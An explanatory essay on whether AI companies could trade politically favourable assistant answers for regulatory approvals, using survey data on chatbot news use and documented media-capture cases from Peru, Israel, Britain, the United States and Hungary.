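# Could AI companies trade favourable political answers for regulatory favours?

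## What the bargain would be, and how much news people get from AI assistants

Owners of newspapers and broadcasters have sometimes given a government favourable coverage and received something in return, such as a licence, state advertising or a merger approval. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, which answer questions in conversation, now tell people about governments too, and the companies behind them also want things from governments. The question is whether an owner, meaning the person or company with the final say over an outlet or an assistant, could make the same trade with an assistant's answers.

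In an invented case, a company that runs a popular assistant has agreed to buy a maker of data-centre equipment, and the purchase needs the economy minister's approval. In March, a user who asks what the minister has achieved gets a paragraph on a new export scheme and another on a rail contract that ran far over budget, including the national auditor's criticism. In June, a few weeks before the decision, the answer to the same question covers the export scheme at length, gives the rail contract half a sentence and leaves out the auditor's criticism. Every statement in the June answer is true. The minister approves the purchase in July.

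The June answer shows slant, a tilt that comes from selection, tone, omission or refusal. It is not an endorsement, which is an open statement of support for a politician, party or government. Refusal counts as slant because an assistant that declines to discuss the rail contract also helps the minister. The July approval may be a regulatory favour, a benefit that a government gives through an official decision (a licence, a merger approval, an exemption, a dropped investigation). If the company softened the answers to get the approval, and the minister gave it at least partly because of the softer answers, the two have made a favour exchange, which is coverage in return for benefits from the government.

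The exchange can rest on an unspoken understanding, which makes it hard to prove because outsiders see the answers and the regulatory decision but not either side's reasons. Media capture is broader and means that a government or private interest controls what nominally independent media report. One softened answer falls far short of that, but many favour exchanges across many outlets could add up to it. A government can also capture an outlet without any exchange, for instance by having a friend buy it.

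### How an assistant produces a news answer

An AI assistant runs on a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. Its developer first trains it on an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the open web. The model learns facts about a minister, for example, along with the tone in which people usually write about that minister. The training text stops at some date, so the model may hold nothing on this month's news. In the next stage, post-training, the developer uses example answers and ratings of the model's own answers to teach it how to behave and what to decline. The company then builds a product around the model. It places a system prompt before every conversation, a set of standing instructions that might, for example, tell the model to give several views on a contested question. For current events the assistant usually adds retrieval,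 which means it runs a search, picks some documents from the results and gives the model passages from them with the user's question. The model writes its answer from all of this. Separate programs called filters may check the question before the model receives it or the draft before the user sees it, and substitute a stock reply for an answer that breaks a rule.

The auditor could have dropped out of the June answer at any of these steps. Perhaps the company released a new model or reworded an instruction, or its search began to rank the ministry's press page above the newspapers. In every case, the user sees one smooth paragraph. *The information ecosystem is being redrawn by AI*, from the Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford, attributes "editorial agency" to AI intermediaries, at least in a functional sense. But a favour exchange would depend on the people who set up the steps,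 and they disclose little. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) separates the trained model from the consumer assistant that runs on it. It lists the guardrails that developers deliberately impose among the sources of an assistant's political answers, and concludes that researchers still know little about the company policies behind them.

### Four things that look like the trade

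Newspaper proprietors have always had politics, and an AI company's owner who believes in the government's programme may tune an assistant to match without any bargain. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, a 2026 paper by Maarten Buyl and colleagues, describes a pattern that could arise this way. The slant is part of a trade only if the answers would have been different had the government had nothing to offer. The best visible clue comes when a new party takes office. An owner acting from conviction would keep favouring the party that lost, while one seeking favours would switch to whoever now decides on mergers. This clue can mislead, because a sincere supporter may also welcome a merger approval, and the prospect of it may have made it easier to become a supporter.

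Obedience to threats is harder to separate from a bargain, because the same official can offer the favour and make the threat. Suppose someone in the ministry lets the company know that the purchase will fail unless the answers improve. This is jawboning, informal pressure by officials on a private company to change what it publishes. A favour leaves the company better off than an even-handed minister's decision would, whereas a threat leaves it worse off unless it complies. But in a merger review the even-handed decision is often in dispute, so the minister may see a telephone call as an offer while the company sees it as a threat. Under authoritarian governments the pressure can be standing policy. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) argues that such states' control of information is reproduced in the guardrails of language models. A developer that blocks a forbidden subject to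 stay in business has obeyed, and may have received no favour in return.

AI companies also lobby, and ordinary lobbying can win the same approval. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) uses the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's definition of regulatory capture, the process by which special interests affect state intervention in any form. (Media capture, by contrast, means control of the media.) *Law Proofing the Future* counts AI among the industries prone to regulatory capture because the technology changes quickly, the companies know much more than their regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Officials who know they lack expertise turn to the companies they oversee for it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that this influence need not be corrupt.

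A lobbyist offers arguments, information or campaign money without changing the assistant's answers. In a favour exchange, the company offers politically favourable answers, which also harms users who think those answers are disinterested and don't know about the bargain. A company can do both at once, and then the lobbying provides an innocent explanation for the regulatory approval.

A model's answers may also favour a government because of its training text, without anyone having decided that they should. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collected 118 million articles from state media in 114 languages and searched for state media in the web crawls used to train language models. Among the state-media pages in English crawls, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. In some languages with little text online, state media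 make up a large share of all of it, up to 17.8% for Uyghur. Hannah Waight and colleagues state their conclusion in the title of their 2026 *Nature* paper, *State media control influences large language models*. If most of what a model was trained on about a government came from that government's own outlets, the model may well describe it favourably, though the model's owner gets nothing in return and may not have noticed.

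The same material can also enter later, when the assistant retrieves sources to answer a question. An inherited tilt is innocent at first, but if the owner discovers it, could correct it, and leaves it in place because it pleases the minister, the owner has begun to trade.

### How many people get news from assistants

Favourable answers would matter little to a minister if few voters saw them. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its annual Digital News Report, reports that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% of respondents in a year. The figure is 17% among 18- to 24-year-olds and 5% in the oldest group. Only 1% of respondents name a chatbot as their main source of news.

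These users differ from typical voters. Of the most intensive news consumers, 18% use chatbots for news, against 7% of people who get news once a day. Use is also high among people who place themselves very far to the left (16%) or right (15%). So for now, a slanted answer mostly reaches people who have other sources to compare it with, and many of them have probably already made up their minds about the minister. But chatbot users are more likely than others to trust news from chatbots (44%, against 17% of non-users and 20% of the whole sample).

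What users ask for matters as much as how many users there are. The most common use, at 42%, is asking a follow-up question about a story, and 35% ask for the latest news. A third ask a chatbot to judge whether a news source is reliable. This use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is low, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. It lets an assistant's owner influence how people judge other news outlets in a way that newspaper proprietors never quite could. For example, an assistant that casts doubt on the paper that broke the rail-contract story helps the minister without mentioning the minister.

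Readers who open the original articles can catch an omission. Across 27 markets, 4% of respondents say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the news source, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. The 4% is a share of all respondents, including those who never use a chatbot for news. In those markets 9% do use one for news, so about four in nine of these users say they click through regularly, though with rounding the true figure could be anywhere from about 37% to 53%. These figures are self-reported, and the Reuters Institute warns that respondents may give answers that reflect well on them. Chatbot users are more likely than users of search or social media to say they click to verify the news, a habit that would expose the June answer.

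A separate Reuters Institute study, *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), includes a similar question about the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. Of people who had seen one in the past week, 33% said they always or often followed its links, 37% sometimes, and 28% rarely or never. Many said they check such answers elsewhere when the subject is politics or health.

The next survey in that series, the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), appeared in October. It covers the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Denmark, Japan and Argentina, as the series has since 2024, and adds Australia, Finland and Norway. Simon (2026), who co-wrote the report, sets out the main results in *AI is becoming an information gateway*.

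| Share of respondents who, in the past week, used generative AI | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| for any purpose | 18% | 34% | 51% |
| to get information | 11% | 24% | 38% |
| to get news | 3% | 6% | 9% |

The 2025 wave used online panels of about 2,000 people per country, which tend to over-represent educated and politically active people. Its researchers disregarded differences of two points or less. The rise of three points a year for news is only just above that threshold, while the growth in the other two rows is far above it.

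The middle row may be the better guide to a favour exchange. Someone who asks what a minister has achieved may not think of it as getting news, and in a survey might count it as researching a topic (24% did this with AI in 2026), answering a factual question (18%) or seeking advice (20%). Election polling also suggests looking beyond news use. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), from the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, reports a poll of 2,140 US adults in late September, shortly before the midterm elections. It found that 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or a ballot issue, and 10% to decide whom to vote for. Labow describes these numbers as few, and they include people who only planned to use AI, so actual use was probably lower. Still, a tenth of adults is a lot of people to consult an assistant about how to vote.

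AI assistants are not the public's main source of news, so arguments that assume they are do not yet hold, and on present trends it would take some years for that to change. If weekly use of assistants for news in the six countries kept rising by three percentage points a year, it would pass half of adults around 2040. If it kept growing by half each year, as it did from 2025 to 2026, it would pass that mark in 2031. Neither projection is a forecast. Only about one in ten weekly users now calls a chatbot their main source of news. At that ratio, if half the population used assistants for news every week, 5% would depend mainly on them. Those users are also divided among several companies, so each company has a smaller share of voters' attention.

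The condition would be met if people gave up other sources, and there are early signs of that. Simon reports that people who use AI for information say they use news sites less, and have cut back even more on search engines. Google sent a third less search traffic to publishers worldwide in the year to November 2025, according to figures the Reuters Institute cites. News executives expect a further fall of 43% over three years.

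AI-written news could also spread more quickly through search engines, because people would not have to change their habits. In the 2026 survey, 57% of respondents had seen or used an AI-generated answer in a search engine within the past week, several times the number who go to an assistant for news. Google currently turns off its AI summaries for certain news queries, especially breaking stories, and shows links to original reporting instead, though it offers summaries for background questions about the same events. If Google dropped that restriction, one company's decision would lead a large part of the public to start reading AI-written news.

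## Recorded bargains between media owners and governments

The fullest record of a government buying coverage comes from Peru, because the official who paid for it kept receipts. Israeli prosecutors have tapes, but their court case is going badly. In Britain and the United States, the public record shows what owners needed, what officials decided and when, but very little about what either side promised.

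### Peru under Fujimori

In the late 1990s, President Alberto Fujimori of Peru wanted a third term, and Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran his intelligence service, bribed the people who could prevent it. McMillan and Zoido's *How to Subvert Democracy* (2004) reconstructs his payments from 1998 to 2000 using signed receipts, contracts and his own videotapes of meetings.

The television owners mainly wanted money. Their channels were heavily in debt, and some had lawsuits that a powerful friend could help with. In return, Montesinos wanted control of the news. His contract with Channel 2 paid the owners $500,000 a month and let him review each day's news programmes before broadcast. The channel needed his written approval to mention a presidential or congressional candidate. The contract also set a penalty for late payment, 1% a day at first and 5% after a week. One tabloid, El Tío, had set prices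 of $5,000 for a full page, $3,000 to $4,000 for a front-page headline, and $500 for a short piece.

Montesinos was buying judges and legislators in the same years, so the prices can be compared.

| Whom Montesinos paid | Usual monthly payment | Estimated monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of the largest television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | more than $3 million (all channels) |
| Members of Congress | $5,000 to $20,000 | less than $300,000 |
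| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | about $250,000 (all judges) |

The total for judges is partly a guess, because McMillan and Zoido had no figures for 26 of them, but the gap is still very large. Channel 4, which had the most viewers, received about five times as much as all the bribed opposition politicians together.

McMillan and Zoido conclude that television was the strongest check on the government. They accept that television owners received larger bribes than judges partly because they were richer, but point out that the owners' debts should have lowered their price. Their own explanation is bargaining power. Fujimori's party had 51 of the 120 seats in Congress and needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos could choose among 69 opposition members, and he bought 17. On the Supreme Court he needed three of the five judges. But he had to buy every widely watched television channel,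 because a single independent one could expose him, so each owner could hold out for more.

Montesinos also cared about audience size. On one tape he dismisses the respected newspaper El Comercio because it printed only 80,000 copies, and worries about Channel 4, which reached two million people. A buyer with his priorities would probably offer little for influence over today's AI assistants, and more as their audience grew.

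Some of what Montesinos gave was closer to a regulatory favour than to a bribe. The owner of Channel 13 received business help and favourable treatment in the courts, and fired a popular commentator. The government let media companies work off unpaid taxes by running advertisements for its health agency. State advertising rose 52% between 1997 and 1999.

Owners who refused the money also risked losing their channels. In 1997 Channel 2, whose majority owner was Baruch Ivcher, broadcast reports on the torture of intelligence agents and on Montesinos's income. The interior ministry then stripped Ivcher, who was born in Israel, of his Peruvian citizenship. Peruvian law barred foreigners from owning a television channel, so a compliant judge handed control to minority shareholders, who later signed the contract for $500,000 a month. Ivcher has said that he turned down $19 million six months before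 he lost his citizenship.

The scheme became public on 14 September 2000, when an opposition congressman played a stolen tape at a press conference. It showed Montesinos handing another politician $15,000 to change sides. Channel N, a small cable station that belonged to El Comercio and had taken no bribes, broadcast the tape repeatedly until the other channels aired it too. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax. Over 1,400 Peruvians faced criminal charges.

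The evidence for the main television deals is about as strong as it could be, and includes signatures, the amounts paid and film of the cash being handed over. It exists only because Montesinos wanted leverage over his accomplices, and he expected the tapes to stay in his office.

### Israel: Mozes, Elovitch and Netanyahu

In November 2019 Israel's attorney general, Avichai Mandelblit, announced charges against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu in three cases, two of which concern news coverage. Netanyahu and the media owners involved deny wrongdoing, and the court has convicted none of them.

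In the first, known as Case 2000, the owner was Arnon Mozes, publisher of the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. He wanted relief from Israel Hayom, a free daily that supported Netanyahu and was taking Yedioth's readers and advertisers. A bill before parliament would have forced Israel Hayom to charge a cover price, according to Globes' *PM trades over hostile journalists in new leaks*. Netanyahu wanted kinder coverage before the election of early 2015. The Times of Israel reports that in one recorded conversation, Mozes said that if they agreed on the law he would do everything he could "to make sure you stay in power as long as you want". BICOM, a British research group on Israel, reports that the two also discussed silencing particular journalists and that Netanyahu talked of brokering a sale of Yedioth to wealthy foreign associates.

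No exchange seems to have taken place, since the bill did not pass and Yedioth stayed hostile. The prosecution alleges that Netanyahu never meant to deliver. In the Justice Ministry's summary of the charges, reproduced in The Times of Israel's *Full text* (2019), Mandelblit alleged that Netanyahu kept the talks going so that Yedioth would hold back its attacks during the campaign. Netanyahu is therefore charged with breach of trust, while Mozes is charged with offering a bribe.

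Netanyahu had made the recordings himself, in secret. Police came across them by accident when they searched the home of his former chief of staff in a separate investigation, as Columbia Journalism Review recounts. Bandel (2026), in *After 94 court days, prosecutors finish cross-examining Netanyahu in corruption trial*, sets out his defence. He testified that he made the tapes to document improper proposals and to have "a card" against Mozes, and that he met Mozes to limit the attacks, with no thought of a deal. He also told the court that nobody had considered favourable or hostile coverage a matter for criminal law. (Bandel writes for Ynet, a news site that belongs to Mozes's group.)

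Case 4000 is the closest parallel to the invented merger case in the first section. Shaul Elovitch controlled Bezeq, Israel's largest telecommunications company, and through it the news site Walla. He wanted approvals for Bezeq's business that Netanyahu could influence as prime minister and, for part of the period, also as communications minister. Prosecutors allege that at a dinner in 2012 Elovitch and his wife agreed that the Netanyahus could make demands about Walla's coverage. They say the Elovitches then pressed Walla's chief executive to comply, and that he told editors to change stories. The Times of Israel's *Media magnates Mozes, Elovitch hit with bribery charges in Netanyahu cases* puts the alleged benefits to Elovitch at about 1.8 billion shekels, or $500 million. Netanyahu faces charges of taking a bribe and breach of trust, and the Elovitches face bribery and obstruction charges.

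The police and Israel's securities regulator built the case together. Its main witness was Shlomo Filber, who had run the communications ministry under Netanyahu and agreed to testify in return for immunity. Filber told police that Netanyahu had instructed him at a meeting to look after Elovitch's interests. In court he said the same instruction had been to keep his distance from Elovitch. *What 100 Benjamin Netanyahu trial hearings can teach about Israeli justice*, by a Jerusalem Post reporter who attended the trial for years, argues that the case fell apart on 29 March 2022, when the prosecutor moved to treat Filber as a hostile witness.

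Ynet's *Why judges want Netanyahu's bribery charge dropped in trial* (2026) lists other weaknesses in the case. The defence showed that the meeting did not happen on the date in the indictment. At the judges' insistence, prosecutors had attached a list of the coverage requests, and they then struggled to prove that Walla's responsiveness to them was exceptional. Politicians' offices often complain to editors, and editors sometimes give way. To prove that the coverage was a bribe, prosecutors had to show how Walla treated people who had nothing to offer its owner. Anyone who accused an AI company of softening its answers for a minister would need to make a similar comparison.

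The judges first told prosecutors in June 2023 that the bribery charge was in difficulty. According to Globes' *Judges propose dropping two of three cases against Netanyahu* (2026), the presiding judge said on 25 November 2026, after Netanyahu had finished testifying, that the chances of conviction in Case 4000 were "low enough to warrant reconsideration". The judges also doubted that the conduct alleged in Case 2000 was an offence.

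These impressions were preliminary and concerned only Netanyahu, and the court dismissed no charges. The Jerusalem Post's *Mandelblit concludes testimony in Benjamin Netanyahu trial, defends investigations* reports a week's pause in early December so that prosecutors could prepare their answer. The Jerusalem Post's *Prosecution officials weigh appeal if Benjamin Netanyahu is acquitted* reports that some of them oppose withdrawing any charge and would appeal against an acquittal. If prosecutors withdraw the bribery charge, the law will treat that as an acquittal on it.

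Neither case establishes that favours were exchanged. The Mozes tapes record an explicit proposal, but neither man carried it out. In the Walla case, there were many requests for coverage, and there were government decisions worth a great deal to the owner, but the evidence linking the two depended on one witness who changed his account.

### Britain: Murdoch and the Leveson Inquiry

Rupert Murdoch owned The Sun, for decades Britain's best-selling daily newspaper, and prime ministers wanted its support, or at least its restraint. His companies repeatedly needed government decisions about what else they could buy. In 1981 he wanted to buy The Times and The Sunday Times without a referral to the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, which might have delayed or blocked the purchase. In 2010 his News Corporation wanted to buy the 61% of the broadcaster BSkyB that it did not already own.

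Margaret Thatcher's government allowed Rupert Murdoch's 1981 purchase of The Times and The Sunday Times without referring it to the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, and his paper The Sun supported the Conservatives for the rest of her time in office. The Sun switched to Tony Blair's Labour Party in March 1997 and back to the Conservatives in September 2009. Murdoch's News Corporation announced its bid for BSkyB in June 2010, a month after the Conservatives returned to power in a coalition. The timing of these switches suggests an owner seeking favours, but The Sun may also have been following its readers, many of whom were changing sides.

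Most of what is known about the private dealings comes from the judge-led Leveson Inquiry, which David Cameron set up in July 2011 after the News of the World, another Murdoch paper, turned out to have hacked a murdered schoolgirl's phone. Murdoch and four prime ministers gave evidence on oath. Shortly before they testified, Thatcher's archive released a note of a lunch in January 1981 at which Murdoch told her about his bid for The Times. According to the note, she only wished him well. John Major testified that in 1997 Murdoch had asked him to change his policy on Europe and said that his papers could not otherwise support the government. Murdoch had already told the inquiry that he never asked a prime minister for anything. Blair said that he had chosen not to take on the press, and denied any deal.

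Leveson's report, *An Inquiry into the Culture, Practices and Ethics of the Press* (2012), found no express bargain between Murdoch and any government. On the BSkyB bid, it found no credible evidence that the minister in charge, Jeremy Hunt, had been biased, though Hunt's adviser had exchanged a stream of friendly messages with News Corporation's lobbyist. News Corporation dropped the bid in July 2011 during the hacking scandal, so the largest possible favour was never granted. (A later bid for Sky, by Murdoch's 21st Century Fox, went through a full merger review.)

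Leveson still concluded that politicians of all parties had been too close to the press for decades, in a way that harmed the public interest. He thought talk of trades and deals was too crude for the relationship between Murdoch and prime ministers, because each side knew what the other wanted and neither needed to ask. This is a judgement about character and circumstance, and a reader may reject it. Even with the power to compel witnesses and documents, the inquiry could not establish whether an unspoken understanding had changed any particular decision.

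### The United States, 2024 to 2026

American broadcasters need the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to license their stations and to approve mergers that transfer those licences. Brendan Carr, whom Donald Trump chose as its chair in January 2025, has openly used that position to press broadcasters about their content. Trump has also sued media companies in his own name.

ABC belongs to Disney, whose stations need FCC licences. Trump sued the network after one of its anchors said that a jury had found him liable for rape, when the verdict was for sexual abuse. In December 2024, a month after Trump won the election, ABC agreed to give $15 million to his future presidential foundation and museum, pay $1 million towards his legal costs and publish a note of regret. ABC said only that it was pleased to have reached an agreement. It had a legal reason to settle, since a judge had refused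 to dismiss the suit. If it also hoped for goodwill, it got little. Within days of becoming FCC chairman, Brendan Carr revived a complaint about ABC's handling of a presidential debate, and in March 2025 he opened an investigation into Disney's diversity policies.

Paramount, the owner of CBS, needed FCC approval for its $8 billion merger with the film company Skydance while Trump was suing it over the editing of a *60 Minutes* interview with his election opponent, Kamala Harris. Many media lawyers thought the suit very weak. On 1 July 2025 Paramount agreed to pay $16 million to settle it, most of it for Trump's future presidential library, but did not apologise. It said the lawsuit was completely separate from the merger and the FCC's review, and one of its chief executives told shareholders that companies often settle to avoid the cost and uncertainty of litigation.

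The FCC approved the merger on 24 July by two votes to one. Skydance had promised in writing to run no diversity programmes, to offer a range of political viewpoints and to appoint an ombudsman for at least two years to examine complaints of bias at CBS. The editorial terms were therefore in the regulator's public file. Supporters could defend them as a push for balance, but they also gave an administration that had complained about CBS a say in how CBS News handled complaints. Paramount's new owners later made Bari Weiss, a prominent critic of the mainstream press, editor-in-chief of CBS News. In December 2025 they launched a hostile bid for Warner Bros. Discovery, which owns CNN, so they needed the government's clearance again.

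The suspension of the comedian Jimmy Kimmel involved something closer to a threat. In September 2025, after the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was killed, Kimmel accused Trump's supporters on his ABC show of trying to score political points from the killing. Two days later Carr said on a podcast that the companies could deal with the matter "the easy way or the hard way". Within hours Nexstar, which owns many of the local stations that carry ABC, announced that it would drop the show, and ABC suspended it. Nexstar was then seeking FCC approval to buy a rival, Tegna, for $6.2 billion, which would take it past the legal limit on how much of the national audience one owner can reach.

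Nexstar said it found the remarks offensive and had decided alone, without any contact with the FCC. Disney said it had acted to avoid inflaming a tense moment, and put Kimmel back on air within a week, after a public outcry and cancelled subscriptions. Nexstar followed a few days later. Carr denied threatening anyone. The FCC approved the Tegna purchase in March 2026, which led to a legal challenge on competition grounds. The approval is not proof that the suspension earned it, since Nexstar had already resumed airing Kimmel by then and the commission's majority favoured looser ownership limits anyway.

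In 2024 the owners of two newspapers stopped their editors from endorsing Kamala Harris for president. The Washington Post, which belongs to Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, announced in October that it would endorse no candidate, although its editorial staff had drafted an endorsement of Harris. Patrick Soon-Shiong, a biotechnology entrepreneur who owns the Los Angeles Times, blocked that paper's endorsement, and its editorials editor resigned. Both owners had a great deal at stake with the next government. Amazon sells cloud computing to the government, Bezos's rocket company Blue Origin competes for its launch contracts, and Soon-Shiong's companies need its approval for their drugs. In 2019 Amazon had argued in court that Trump's hostility to Bezos cost it a $10 billion defence contract.

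Bezos wrote that there had been no quid pro quo and that he had consulted neither campaign. He argued that endorsements change few votes and make newspapers look biased. He conceded that he was "not an ideal owner" when it came to the appearance of conflict. He also acknowledged that Blue Origin's chief executive had met Trump on the day of the announcement, but said he had not known about the meeting beforehand. Soon-Shiong said that he had asked the editorial board for a factual comparison of the two candidates instead of an endorsement. Either explanation may be true, but both owners adopted their principle less than two weeks before an election that Trump might win. An owner gives up very little by withholding an endorsement, which puts nothing false into print, just as an AI assistant says nothing false when it refuses to discuss a minister's record.

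### What the cases have in common

In most of these cases, the owner's larger interests lay outside the news. Elovitch had a telephone company, Murdoch wanted a broadcaster, and Bezos had cloud contracts and a rocket company. Walla and The Washington Post were small parts of their owners' fortunes, and an owner may accept damage to a small asset to protect a large one. Mozes was the exception because he wanted protection for the newspaper itself. Google's assistant, Gemini, is also one product of a company with much larger interests in search and advertising.

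The terms were seldom written down, but Montesinos wanted signatures because he could not otherwise trust his accomplices, and Skydance put its promises in writing because the FCC could then present them as public policy. The evidence for the other bargains consists of conversations, timing and testimony, and much of it surfaced by luck. Somebody stole a tape in Lima, Israeli police were searching a house for another reason, and Murdoch testified under oath because of a phone-hacking scandal. There are probably other bargains that were never exposed, though nobody knows how many. Economists have looked for them indirectly by comparing the state advertising that newspapers received with what they published, for instance in Hungary.

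## What statistical studies of bought coverage show

A newspaper that prints little about government corruption and carries many government advertisements may be selling its silence. Alternatively, its owner may support the government, and officials may prefer to advertise in a paper that shares their views. Or its readers may support the government and not want to read about its scandals. The paper might then print few such stories to keep its sales up, and a state lottery might advertise there to reach those readers. A trade, the owner's beliefs or the readers' tastes could each cause government money and favourable coverage to appear together. To tell these causes apart, researchers need an event that changes one without changing the others.

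### Hungary before 2015

Several such events occurred in Hungary. Viktor Orbán, leader of the right-wing party Fidesz, was prime minister from 1998 to 2002 and again from 2010 to 2026. His college roommate Lajos Simicska owned Magyar Nemzet, the main right-wing daily, and Simicska's business group later bought other media. Szeidl and Szucs (2017), in *Media Capture through Favor Exchange*, traced the advertising in these outlets from 1994 to 2016. All the figures below on Hungarian advertising and corruption coverage up to 2016 come from that working paper. *Econometrica* published a revised version in 2021.

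The two economists had monthly records of the advertisements that the 500 largest private advertisers and the 200 largest state-owned firms, such as the national lottery and the utilities, placed in most Hungarian media. They used the private firms as a benchmark because private firms advertise to win customers, so how they divide their budgets between two newspapers shows roughly what each paper's audience is worth. A state-owned firm that sells to the same public should divide its budget in much the same way, unless it has some other purpose.

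Under left-wing governments, state-owned firms split their advertising between Magyar Nemzet and its left-wing rival Népszabadság much as private firms did, roughly in line with circulation. Under Orbán, state-owned firms shifted their spending towards Magyar Nemzet. In the main estimate, the shift is 37 percentage points beyond any shift by private firms. This estimate gives more weight to firms that spend more, and weighting every firm equally reduces it to between 27 and 29 points. Ministries shifted about as much as state-owned firms. Hospitals and theatres, which politicians probably control less tightly, shifted much less.

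State-owned firms might simply have wanted to reach different people when the right was in power. To address this, Szeidl and Szucs looked at what happened when outlets changed owners and when Simicska fell out with Orbán.

| Event | Outlets, and the market they belong to | Share of state-owned firms' advertising, before and after | Private firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbán returns to power, 2010 | Magyar Nemzet, among the two main dailies | 43%, then up to 91% | followed circulation |
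| Simicska's partner buys Metropol, 2011 | Metropol, among all dailies | 20%, then 50% | almost no change |
| Orbán returns to power, 2010 | billboards that Simicska's group had bought in 2009 | under 30%, then over 80% | stayed under 30% |
| Simicska breaks with Orbán, 2015 | Magyar Nemzet and Metropol, among all dailies | over 60%, then under 20% | no change |

Metropol was a free tabloid that commuters picked up in underground stations, and it carried little politics. Within a month of the sale, state-owned firms more than doubled the share of their newspaper advertising that they placed in it. In the year before, they had shown no sign of shifting their advertising to Metropol faster than private firms did. The paper's readership cannot have changed much in a month, so it does not explain the jump.

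Shared belief, the other rival explanation, doesn't easily explain why state-owned firms moved to Simicska's billboards after the 2010 election. A government might pay a conservative newspaper because it likes conservative journalism, but billboards carry no journalism. The firms might have been subsidising Magyar Nemzet indirectly, though Szeidl and Szucs point out that the paper was already profitable. Its publisher's average annual profit roughly tripled between 2002–2009 and 2010–2014, which also makes it unlikely that the government was getting cheap advertising from a friend.

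In return, Fidesz benefited from the billboards too. In the 2010 and 2014 election campaigns, it placed a share of its billboard advertising with Simicska's companies that was 31 percentage points higher than private firms' share, while other parties' share was 22 points lower. In the elections before his group bought the companies, the parties and private firms had used these billboards to a similar extent. Szeidl and Szucs infer that the companies gave Fidesz discounts and rationed space for its opponents.

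### The break of 2015 and the sale of Origo

In February 2015 several senior journalists at Magyar Nemzet resigned on the same day, and Simicska insulted Orbán in interviews. State-owned firms had begun withdrawing their advertising from Simicska's newspapers and billboards shortly before this public quarrel, and they finished within months of it. The audiences and the choices of private advertisers stayed the same.

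To measure what the newspapers gave in return, Szeidl and Szucs listed scandals involving alleged abuse of public money, chose keywords for each and counted the articles that mentioned at least one scandal. Before the break, Magyar Nemzet covered corruption about as rarely as Magyar Hírlap, a smaller right-wing daily with a different owner. Afterwards, its share of such articles rose by 1.25 percentage points relative to Magyar Hírlap's and came close to that of the left-wing Népszabadság. Only 1.3% of Magyar Hírlap's articles were about corruption, so the increase meant that Magyar Nemzet was giving the subject about 70% more space.

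This is weaker evidence about coverage than about advertising. Simicska had just quarrelled publicly with Prime Minister Orbán, and he may have turned his newspaper against the government out of anger, whether or not money was at stake. Some of Orbán's supporters may also have stopped reading it, leaving an audience more interested in scandal. Szeidl and Szucs accept that the quarrel could have affected demand.

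The news site Origo is a cleaner case, since most readers would not have noticed its changes of editor and owner. Its owner, the Hungarian subsidiary of the German company Telekom, replaced the editor in August 2014, allegedly under government pressure after Origo had investigated a scandal. In January 2016 Telekom sold the site to a business group with links to a cousin of the central bank's governor, who was an ally of Orbán. The comparison is with Index, Origo's main competitor, which was about equally popular. After the change of editor, state-owned firms moved 17 to 21 points more of their advertising to Origo than private firms did, and Origo's corruption coverage fell by 0.5 points relative to Index. After the change of owner, the difference in advertising was 49 to 61 points and the fall in corruption coverage was 1.65 points.

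Telekom's role is more relevant to AI companies than Simicska's. It was a foreign telephone company with no obvious ideological reason to help Orbán, and a news site was a small part of its business. If the allegation about the editor is true, Telekom gave way for reasons that had little to do with belief. Advertising may not have been the main reason, because a telephone company usually has more at stake with its regulators, but the advertising data cannot show whether that was the case.

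After the break with Simicska, the government spread its favours among several owners. Szeidl and Szucs found no direct business ties between the new owners of Origo, the television channel TV2 and the daily Magyar Idők, and little sign that they were personally close to Orbán. Procurement contracts also helped pay for the new media. According to the International Press Institute's *The rise of KESMA*, companies owned by Lőrinc Mészáros, one of the main buyers of media on Fidesz's behalf, won government tenders worth €1.67 billion between 2018 and 2020.

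### Belief and payment together

The revised article, *Media Capture Through Favor Exchange* (Szeidl and Szucs, 2021), estimates how much of the friendly coverage came from owners' beliefs and how much from payment. It uses a structural model, a set of equations that describe how owners and the government make choices, and estimates the unknown quantities in those equations from the data. The estimates rely on changes in coverage under the same owner. An owner's convictions probably stay much the same from one year to the next, so if coverage shifts when the payments do, the payments are the more likely cause.

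Szeidl and Szucs conclude that both belief and payment mattered, and that advertising aimed at particular outlets can change what they publish. This result depends more heavily on the model's assumptions than the jumps in the table do. The model also implies that government supporters end up buying newspapers, because such advertising makes a newspaper more profitable to them than to other investors. An owner's sincere belief may then be no evidence against the coverage having been bought, because the money attracted an owner who held that belief.

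István Elek, a media adviser to Orbán's first Fidesz-led government, argued in 1999 that companies, including state-owned ones, had been favouring left-wing papers for political reasons, and that the government should at least ask state-owned firms to stop discriminating against the right-wing press. Bátorfy and Urbán (2019) quote him in *State advertising as an instrument of transformation of the media market* but have no data from the mid-1990s to check his complaint. Szeidl and Szucs, using data that cover those years, find that under the left-wing governments, state-owned firms gave the right-wing Magyar Nemzet a share of their advertising about ten percentage points larger than private firms did. State-owned firms therefore did not favour the left.

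### After Orbán's defeat in 2026

Orbán lost the April 2026 election by a landslide. ABC News' *Hungarian journalists feel the pressure lifting after Orbán’s defeat* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that state advertising in outlets tied to Fidesz has dried up, and that scores of them have closed or sharply cut back. According to the watchdog Mérték Media Monitor, such outlets received up to 90% of state advertising revenue under Orbán.

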